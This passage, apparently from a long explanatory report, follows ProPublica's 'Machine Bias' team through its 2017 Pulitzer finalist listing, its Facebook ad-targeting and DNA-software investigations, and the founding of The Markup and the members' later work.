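
One of the seven jurors, Scott Klein, almost certainly worked at ProPublica when the jury met in early 2017. The 2017 jury list gives his title, deputy managing editor, but not his employer. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2018 Pulitzer Prize Nominating Jurors* (2018) lists him with the same title at ProPublica. According to Talking Biz News, he had ProPublica colleagues as early as 2009 and stayed for more than 14 years. ProPublica's editor-in-chief, Stephen Engelberg, had also been on the Pulitzer Board since 2012, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Pulitzer Prize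 Board 2016-2017*.

The organization recruits its judges from the newsrooms that compete for the prizes, so jurors may not judge entries from their own news organizations, and Board members must withdraw from discussions of theirs. The Federalist's *Research Finds Connection Between Pulitzer Prize Winners And Board's Media Affiliations* (2019), an opinion-site article criticizing the secrecy of the process, reported that jurors and Board members physically recuse themselves.

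If Klein recused himself, six jurors judged ProPublica's entry. No public record has turned up of what he or Engelberg did in 2017, and nothing suggests that either broke the rule. A recusal did become public in an unrelated case in 2019, when the prizes' administrator, Dana Canedy, told The Washington Times that Steve Coll, a Board member whose wife was an author, had taken no part in that year's voting on books.

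The Federalist counted ProPublica among a dozen publications that had won most of their Pulitzers while a current or former editor or publisher was on the Board, and pointed to its prizes in 2016 and 2017. But ProPublica had also won in 2010 and 2011, before Engelberg joined. Board connections also do little to explain the Explanatory Reporting result, because the winning side had one too. Aminda Marqués González of the Miami Herald joined the Board in the same year as Engelberg, according to The Pulitzer Prizes.

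### ProPublica's other Pulitzer entry

ProPublica shared the 2017 Pulitzer Prize for Public Service with the New York Daily News, but for a different project from "Machine Bias", by different people. The winning stories exposed how the police had abused eviction rules to oust hundreds of people, most of them poor minorities, according to The Pulitzer Prizes.

Sarah Ryley of the Daily News did most of the reporting. She had been working on the story since early 2014, and in the spring of 2015 she arranged to meet Eric Umansky, an editor at ProPublica, partly because she needed to build databases and the police were doing little to help. She told Poynter that the 13 laws that followed were the real validation of the work.

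The Public Service prize goes to news organizations, not individuals, and Poynter did not name any of the five "Machine Bias" journalists among the contributors. Calling any of them a 2017 Pulitzer winner because of that prize would be a mistake.

### Two other awards

The series also won the Scripps Howard Foundation's award for Digital Innovation. ProPublica's announcement of this award was about technique, while the Pulitzer citation was mainly about explanation. ProPublica credited the same five people with using data analysis to "reverse engineer algorithms", getting readers to supply crucial data, and knocking on doors in several states. The findings it listed were about courts, Amazon and Facebook, the same three areas as in the Pulitzer citation.

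"Reverse engineer" somewhat overstates what the team did. It came close with Amazon's ranking, but its test of COMPAS didn't require working out the formula and couldn't have revealed it. ProPublica was more careful about race in the announcement than in the headline of the COMPAS article. It wrote that such algorithms "can be biased against black defendants", which is easier to defend than a flat statement that the software is biased.

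ProPublica also wrote that a White House report had cited the series, that it had "sparked criminal justice policy changes in several states" and that it had led Facebook to reform its advertising policy. The Facebook change is well documented. The criminal justice claim is hard to check because ProPublica didn't name the states or their policies in the announcement.

The Online News Association recognized a smaller body of work, naming Breaking the Black Box, the group of explainers within the series, a 2017 finalist for Topical Reporting among medium-sized newsrooms. The team wrote the project description, so it reflects what the journalists wanted credit for, not what the judges thought. They emphasized the mix of text, video, crowdsourcing and downloadable tools, and reported that the interest categories readers had sent in were then the most downloaded data set in ProPublica's data store.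 The findings they described don't include the COMPAS analysis.

All three organizations named the same five people, but in different orders. Parris is last in the Pulitzer listing and second in the Online News Association's. The higher position suits a project that depended on readers' contributions.

### What the judges could and couldn't assess

The Pulitzer listing is good evidence that experienced journalists thought the team had explained a difficult subject unusually well. Their choice of the word "rigorous" is also some evidence that they respected the methods. They had reason to, since the team had published its methodology and data, and according to the organization's current guidelines, the best journalism "is transparent about its sources and methods".

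The finalist listing is weak evidence that the team's statistics were sound. The citation doesn't mention the dispute over COMPAS or which measure of fairness a court should use. The jurors were editors, a reporter, a publisher, a journalism director and a former journalism professor, and they had a few days to judge the whole category. Klein had once been ProPublica's senior editor for news applications, so he may have known the team's methods better than the others, but he was the one juror who couldn't judge the entry. No one involved knew that the team had miscounted recidivism, an error Barenstein found two years later.

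Pulitzer judges have missed problems much more serious than a miscount. In Pulitzer on the Road's *Transcript for David Remnick, Carlos Lozada and Nicole Carroll*, Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker and a Board member, recalled that The Washington Post had to return a prize after discovering that its reporter Janet Cooke had invented her story about a child addicted to heroin.

Critics can affect the Board's decision without proving their case. The fertilizer industry once lobbied the Board against a Seattle Times finalist series on toxic waste. David Boardman of the Times told Poynter (2008) that "the board doesn't have time to investigate every claim" and that, given two strong entries, it would probably choose the one without a complaint. However, no complaint to the Board from Northpointe is known, and the scale of the Panama Papers is enough to explain why ProPublica lost.

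The judges may well have known about the dispute. For the 2017 prizes, the Pulitzer organization replaced entry letters with a questionnaire, which in most categories asked whether anyone had seriously challenged the work's accuracy or fairness and how the entrant had responded. Northpointe's critique and the rejoinder by Flores and colleagues were already public, so ProPublica had both to report. Its answers don't appear to be public, so it is unclear how much the jurors learned about the criticism or whether they read any of it in the critics' own words.

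## What did the five journalists do afterwards?

Angwin, Larson, Mattu and Kirchner kept investigating technology after the April 2017 Pulitzer announcement, first at ProPublica and then at The Markup, a newsroom that Angwin and Larson started in 2018. Parris did not move to The Markup. He also has no byline on ProPublica's two main Facebook stories of late 2017, which Angwin wrote with Ariana Tobin and others.

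### Selling ads to "Jew haters"

In September 2017 ProPublica received a tip that Facebook let advertisers target people interested in the topic "Jew hater". In *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach 'Jew Haters'*, Angwin, Varner and Tobin (2017) bought an ad to test this, as the team had done with Facebook's race filters a year earlier. The category existed, but its 2,274 people were too few for Facebook to sell on their own. The reporters added three similar, tiny categories, then the Nazi Party and the SS, which Facebook listed as employers. The audience was still too small for Facebook, so they added 194,600 people interested in a German far-right party. Facebook approved this ad and two others, each within 15 minutes. The three ads cost $30 in total and reached 5,897 people.

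The openly anti-Semitic topics supplied only about 2,300 of the roughly 200,000 people the first ad targeted, so few of the people who saw it may have chosen such a topic. The purchase proved that the categories were for sale but did not show whether anyone else had used them, and Facebook said such use was not widespread. ProPublica thought an algorithm had probably created the categories from the jobs and fields of study that members entered in their profiles. Facebook removed most of them after the reporters asked about them. DW's *Facebook says sorry for anti-Semitic ads* (2017) reported that the company also apologized.

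Facebook had promised to keep ethnic filters out of housing ads, but when ProPublica tested the system again in 2017, it could still buy dozens of ads that excluded people by race, religion, gender and other protected categories. Facebook then changed its screening a second time, according to ProPublica's *Employers Used Facebook to Keep Women and Older Workers From Seeing Job Ads*.

### The Political Ad Collector and the job ads

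The team's next tool, the Political Ad Collector, came out the same month. An online political ad may appear for only a few hours, and only to the people its buyer has chosen, so a false one can escape notice. ProPublica's *Help Us Monitor Political Ads Online* asked readers to install the tool, a browser extension that copied the ads in their Facebook feeds. An algorithm guessed which ads were political, and ProPublica put those in a public database. Three German news organizations recruited readers for the first trial, before Germany's election of 24 September 2017.

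The extension also opened the menu on each ad and copied Facebook's explanation of why the member was seeing it. By January 2019 more than 16,000 people had taken part, and the database held over 100,000 political ads. That month Facebook blocked the tool. Browsers mark whether a click comes from a person or a program, and Facebook began rejecting programs' clicks on that one button. The company said it was enforcing its terms of service and that such extensions could expose people's information. ProPublica replied that a program could still like a page or click through an ad.

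Facebook had broken the extension before, though some of the changes that did so were probably aimed at ad blockers. The extension found ads by searching for the word "Sponsored", and in 2018 Facebook inserted invisible letters that made the word read "SpSonSsoSredS" to a computer. The Globe and Mail in Toronto got the extension running again in 2019, according to Nieman Lab's *ProPublica's Facebook-monitoring political ad tool (which Facebook fought) is alive again* (2019), and the business site Quartz later took it over.

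The collector's most consequential finding was that some job ads were aimed at particular ages, which reporters noticed while reviewing the readers' ads. In *Dozens of companies are using Facebook to exclude older workers from job ads*, a joint investigation with The New York Times, Angwin, Scheiber and Tobin (2017) named employers including Amazon, Verizon and Facebook itself. Verizon had aimed an ad for financial analysts at people aged 25 to 36, and United Parcel Service had aimed one for part-time package handlers at people aged 18 to 24. Federal law forbids age discrimination in hiring against people aged 40 or older.

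Rob Goldman, a Facebook vice president, called age targeting "an accepted industry practice". Target, State Farm and UPS said the ads were part of wider campaigns that reached all ages. ProPublica couldn't test that defense with its readers' data, which showed whom an employer had chosen for one ad but not where else the job had appeared. But in making this defense, the companies didn't dispute that they had used age. ProPublica also pointed out that an older person can pick up a magazine for teenagers and read its ads, but a Facebook member never learns of an ad aimed at someone else.

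### What the Facebook stories caused

The job-ad story clearly prompted some responses. LinkedIn changed its system after ProPublica bought an age-restricted ad there, and Amazon said it had corrected its ads. Two days after publication, two senators wrote to companies to ask how many job ads they targeted by age. ProPublica's *AARP and Key Senators Urge Companies to End Age Bias in Recruiting on Facebook* described the letter as a reaction to the story.

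The lawsuits are harder to trace to the reporting. Angwin's biography on the *Team* page of Proof News, a newsroom she founded later, says her work "prompted several discrimination lawsuits against Facebook". That is plausible for *Mobley v. Facebook*, a suit over race filed in November 2016, soon after the story about excluding people by race. But the Communications Workers of America, a union, sued over age discrimination on the day the job-ad story appeared, and its lawyers said they had found the ads themselves. The story quotes one of those lawyers, so the reporters and the lawyers evidently knew of each other's work, but that doesn't show that the story led to the suit.

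In March 2019 Facebook settled five cases, including *Mobley*, for about $5 million, most of it for legal costs. It agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or zip code, or within a radius of less than 15 miles. It also cut the interest categories available to these advertisers from several thousand to a few hundred. ProPublica wrote that the agreement "follows reporting by ProPublica since 2016". The union's suit against the employers continued, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*.

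Later in 2019 it emerged that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints, had found "reasonable cause" to believe that seven employers had broken the law with their Facebook ads. The union, the American Civil Liberties Union and private lawyers had filed the complaints after the reporting. Such a finding can lead to a settlement or a lawsuit but is not a verdict.

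The 2022 federal case is the furthest from the team's work. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, it grew out of a complaint that the federal housing department had initiated itself. The government also went beyond the filters ProPublica had tested, alleging that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who saw a housing ad, even when the advertiser excluded nobody. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles Lawsuit over Discrimination in Housing Advertising Tool* (2022) reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and built a new system to reduce the disparities, but denied wrongdoing.

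### Kirchner and the DNA software

In September 2017, ProPublica and The New York Times published Kirchner's investigation of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program New York City's crime laboratory had written to interpret traces containing DNA from several people. The software could help send people to prison, and the lab estimated that it had used it in about 1,350 cases.

FST produced a likelihood ratio. For Mayer Herskovic the ratio was 133, meaning that the DNA found would be 133 times as probable if he had contributed to the mixture as if an unrelated stranger had. A judge convicted him of a gang assault in Brooklyn after the lab tested 97.9 trillionths of a gram of DNA from the victim's sneaker. No other physical evidence tied him to the attack, and no witness identified him at trial.

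The article, which Pacific Standard reprinted as *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, misstated the figure. It said the DNA was "133 times more likely than not" to be Herskovic's, but the ratio alone can't establish how likely the DNA was to be his. If the DNA was equally likely to have come from any of 1,000 men, including Herskovic, the odds that it was his would have been 1 to 999 before the test. Multiplying by 133 gives 133 to 999, a probability of about 12 percent. The error resembles the team's earlier confusion over which group its COMPAS percentages described, and it made the evidence against Herskovic sound stronger than it was.

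Kirchner's article was mainly about whether FST calculated its ratios correctly. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defense in another case, had read the code and found that the program dropped valuable data in ways its users might not notice. The lab called the criticisms stylistic and stood by the results. In September 2016, a year before the article came out, the lab had told its clients that it would replace FST in January 2017, so the article did not cause the lab to abandon the program.

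In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni let the defense examine the code for the New York crime lab's DNA analysis software but forbade lawyers and experts to share it. On 25 September 2017, ProPublica asked her to lift the order, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, and she did so in October. ProPublica reported in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* that anyone could now read the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

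An appeals court threw out Herskovic's conviction in October 2018. According to New York Appellate Digest, the court said that FST had relied on a general Caucasian population and ignored the genetic history of Hasidic Jews, the community Herskovic belongs to. His lawyer had told ProPublica that she already planned to make that argument, and there is no sign that the reporting caused the reversal. The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, later ruled in *People v Williams* that a trial judge should have held a hearing on FST's reliability before admitting its results, though it considered the error harmless in that case.

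At a City Council hearing on 16 October 2017, witnesses and a committee report also cited the COMPAS article in support of a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their decision-making algorithms. The mayor's data office and the city's technology department opposed the bill as written, and its sponsor, James Vacca, promised to revise it.

### Founding The Markup and falling out

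Angwin and Larson left ProPublica in April 2018 to build a newsroom of about 20 people that would do what their small team had done. Angwin told Schmidt that they had discussed building it inside ProPublica, but everyone agreed it would be better to do it separately. She and Larson had not raised any money when they left. They recruited Sue Gardner, the former head of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, as executive director. Angwin became editor-in-chief and Larson managing editor, and Mattu and Varner joined them from ProPublica. In September 2018 their newsroom, The Markup (2018), announced $20 million from craigslist founder Craig Newmark and $2 million from the Knight Foundation.

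On 22 April 2019, about three months before the planned launch, Gardner fired Angwin by email and Larson took her job. Angwin had already told Newmark in a letter that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication". She also wrote that Gardner rated job candidates by how negative they were about technology companies and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". The Columbia Journalism Review reprinted the letter in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019).

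Gardner and Larson said instead that the reason was Angwin's failure to build the organization fast enough. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), Gardner said that Angwin had hired three of the seven people due by December, disliked meetings and spent almost a month of the first year away from the office. Gardner said the spreadsheet also covered candidates' experience, and recorded their views on the industry because she wanted skeptics. She said the headline had come up in a discussion about being direct. Larson confirmed that he and Angwin had stopped getting on.

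Neither account is absurd, and the two sides agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both accepted that the spreadsheet existed and that attitudes to technology companies were a factor in it. Angwin admitted that meetings were "not my favorite thing" and that a compromise on advocacy might have been possible. All seven members of the editorial staff backed her in a statement, saying that she ran effective meetings and had kept them on course for the July launch. They had worked under her and knew her management directly, but she had also hired them, so they may have been partial. Five of the seven resigned, including Mattu and Kirchner.

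The donors settled the dispute by saying they would reassess their support. On 24 May Newmark announced that Gardner and Larson had left. In August The Markup (2019) named Angwin editor-in-chief again, with the media lawyer Nabiha Syed as president. Both would report to an independent board, so neither would have the power over the other that Gardner had used. Mattu and Kirchner were on the new staff list. The Markup began publishing in 2020, without either of Angwin's original co-founders.

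### How the method changed

Angwin described The Markup's approach as the scientific method. Reporters began with a tip or a hunch and turned it into a claim that evidence could refute. In her farewell letter for The Markup, she contrasted a hot take, "Facebook is irredeemably bad," with the hypothesis that Facebook had broken its promise to stop recommending political groups during the presidential election. The Markup found that the hypothesis was true. Before starting a project, reporters filled in a checklist that put the number of people affected ahead of novelty.

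Angwin also warned against searching a data set for a story, because doing so usually leads to something merely interesting. The job-ad investigation is a counterexample from her own career, since it came from data that readers had collected for another purpose. It worked partly because the reporters could draw a hypothesis from the law once they saw an age range on a job ad.

Each methodology included a section on limitations. In The Markup's study of racial bias in mortgage approvals, the reporter Emmanuel Martinez disclosed that he could not get applicants' credit scores, which the government does not release. Kirchner worked with Martinez and Malena Carollo on the series, "Denied". Angwin wrote that three federal agencies cited the analysis when they announced a plan to combat mortgage discrimination. That is better evidence of influence than the European law she mentioned in connection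 with The Markup's study of Google search results, because she did not indicate that lawmakers had used that study.

Angwin used the term "adversarial review" for giving the subject of an investigation the data, code and analysis, but not the article, before publication. She reasoned that nobody has a stronger incentive than the subject to find mistakes. Northpointe had disputed the COMPAS analysis before ProPublica published it, so The Markup was making a routine of something the team had already partly done.

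The COMPAS dispute also exposes a weakness in the idea. Northpointe did not notice that the team had counted too many reoffenders, a mistake that made the company's product look better. Hostile readers look hardest for mistakes that hurt them, so it takes someone with no stake in the result to find the others. Angwin also used outside statisticians and subject experts, who are a better safeguard against such errors.

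### Citizen Browser, Amazon and Blacklight

In 2016 the team gathered Facebook data from readers who volunteered, and called the result unscientific. Mattu's Citizen Browser project at The Markup improved directly on that method. The Markup built a tool that collected anonymized data from people's Facebook feeds, then hired a survey firm to assemble a national panel of users willing to install it. More than 1,000 people took part. The Markup used the data in nearly two dozen investigations, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Markup* entry, and in a public dashboard that compared the news popular with users of different ages, genders and voting preferences.

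Angwin called the panel representative. It was large enough for many questions, since a sample's precision depends mainly on its own size and very little on the size of the population. Recruitment is the weaker point, because people who let journalists record their Facebook feeds may differ from people who refuse, and a survey firm can balance a panel by age or politics without removing that difference.

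The Markup also investigated whether Amazon, which the team had first tested in 2016, favored its own brands in search results. Across thousands of searches, Amazon's brands and exclusive products made up 5.8 percent of the products but held the top position 19.5 percent of the time. Those products might have been better, so Leon Yin compared how well being an Amazon brand, having high ratings and having many reviews each predicted the top position. He used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and measures how much each factor helps to predict the result. Being an Amazon brand predicted the top position far better than any other factor tested. This makes it less likely that better products explain the result, though the method can't rule out a factor that Yin didn't measure.

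Mattu also built Blacklight, a tool that runs a series of privacy tests on any website in real time, so a reporter can check a site on the day it becomes news. ProPublica later used it to show that online pharmacies selling abortion pills were sharing sensitive data with Google and other companies.

Another Markup series, "Prediction: Bias", examined software that police use to predict where crime will happen. It won a national Edward R. Murrow Award for a team that included Annie Gilbertson, who later joined Angwin at Proof News. Princeton CITP's *Surya Mattu* page credits him with two Murrow awards for work at The Markup, so he probably shared that one.

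### After The Markup

Mattu took the idea of building tools for reporters to Princeton University. In November 2022 its Center for Information Technology Policy launched the Digital Witness Lab, which he set up with Micha Gorelick and leads. Their first project, WhatsApp Watch, monitors how misinformation spreads through public WhatsApp groups. The Brown Institute's *WhatsApp Watch team members launch the Digital Witness Lab* listed India, Brazil and the Philippines among the countries the project would cover. WhatsApp is harder to study than Facebook's ads because outsiders can't see most conversations. The lab later worked with a reporter on how India's governing party, the BJP, campaigns through WhatsApp in the northern town of Mandi. The party reportedly runs about 5 million groups, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

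Larson's ProPublica profile lists him as a reporter there. The first story on the profile reported that hundreds of servers holding patients' X-rays and MRI scans were so poorly protected that anyone with a web browser or a few lines of code could view the images. Larson had done similar work before The Markup, when ProPublica tested the internet security of four Trump properties in 2017.

Angwin stepped down as editor of The Markup in 2022, stayed on as editor-at-large, and left early the next year. She then founded Proof News, where she is executive director. Its best-known investigation found that major technology companies had trained AI models on material from YouTube creators without the creators' knowledge. Gilbertson, Proof's managing editor, was one of the two reporters on that investigation. Angwin is also a contributing Opinion writer for The New York Times and directs a project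 on independent media at Harvard's Shorenstein Center. She also co-wrote *On Courage*, a book about dissent that Mariner Books scheduled for 2026.
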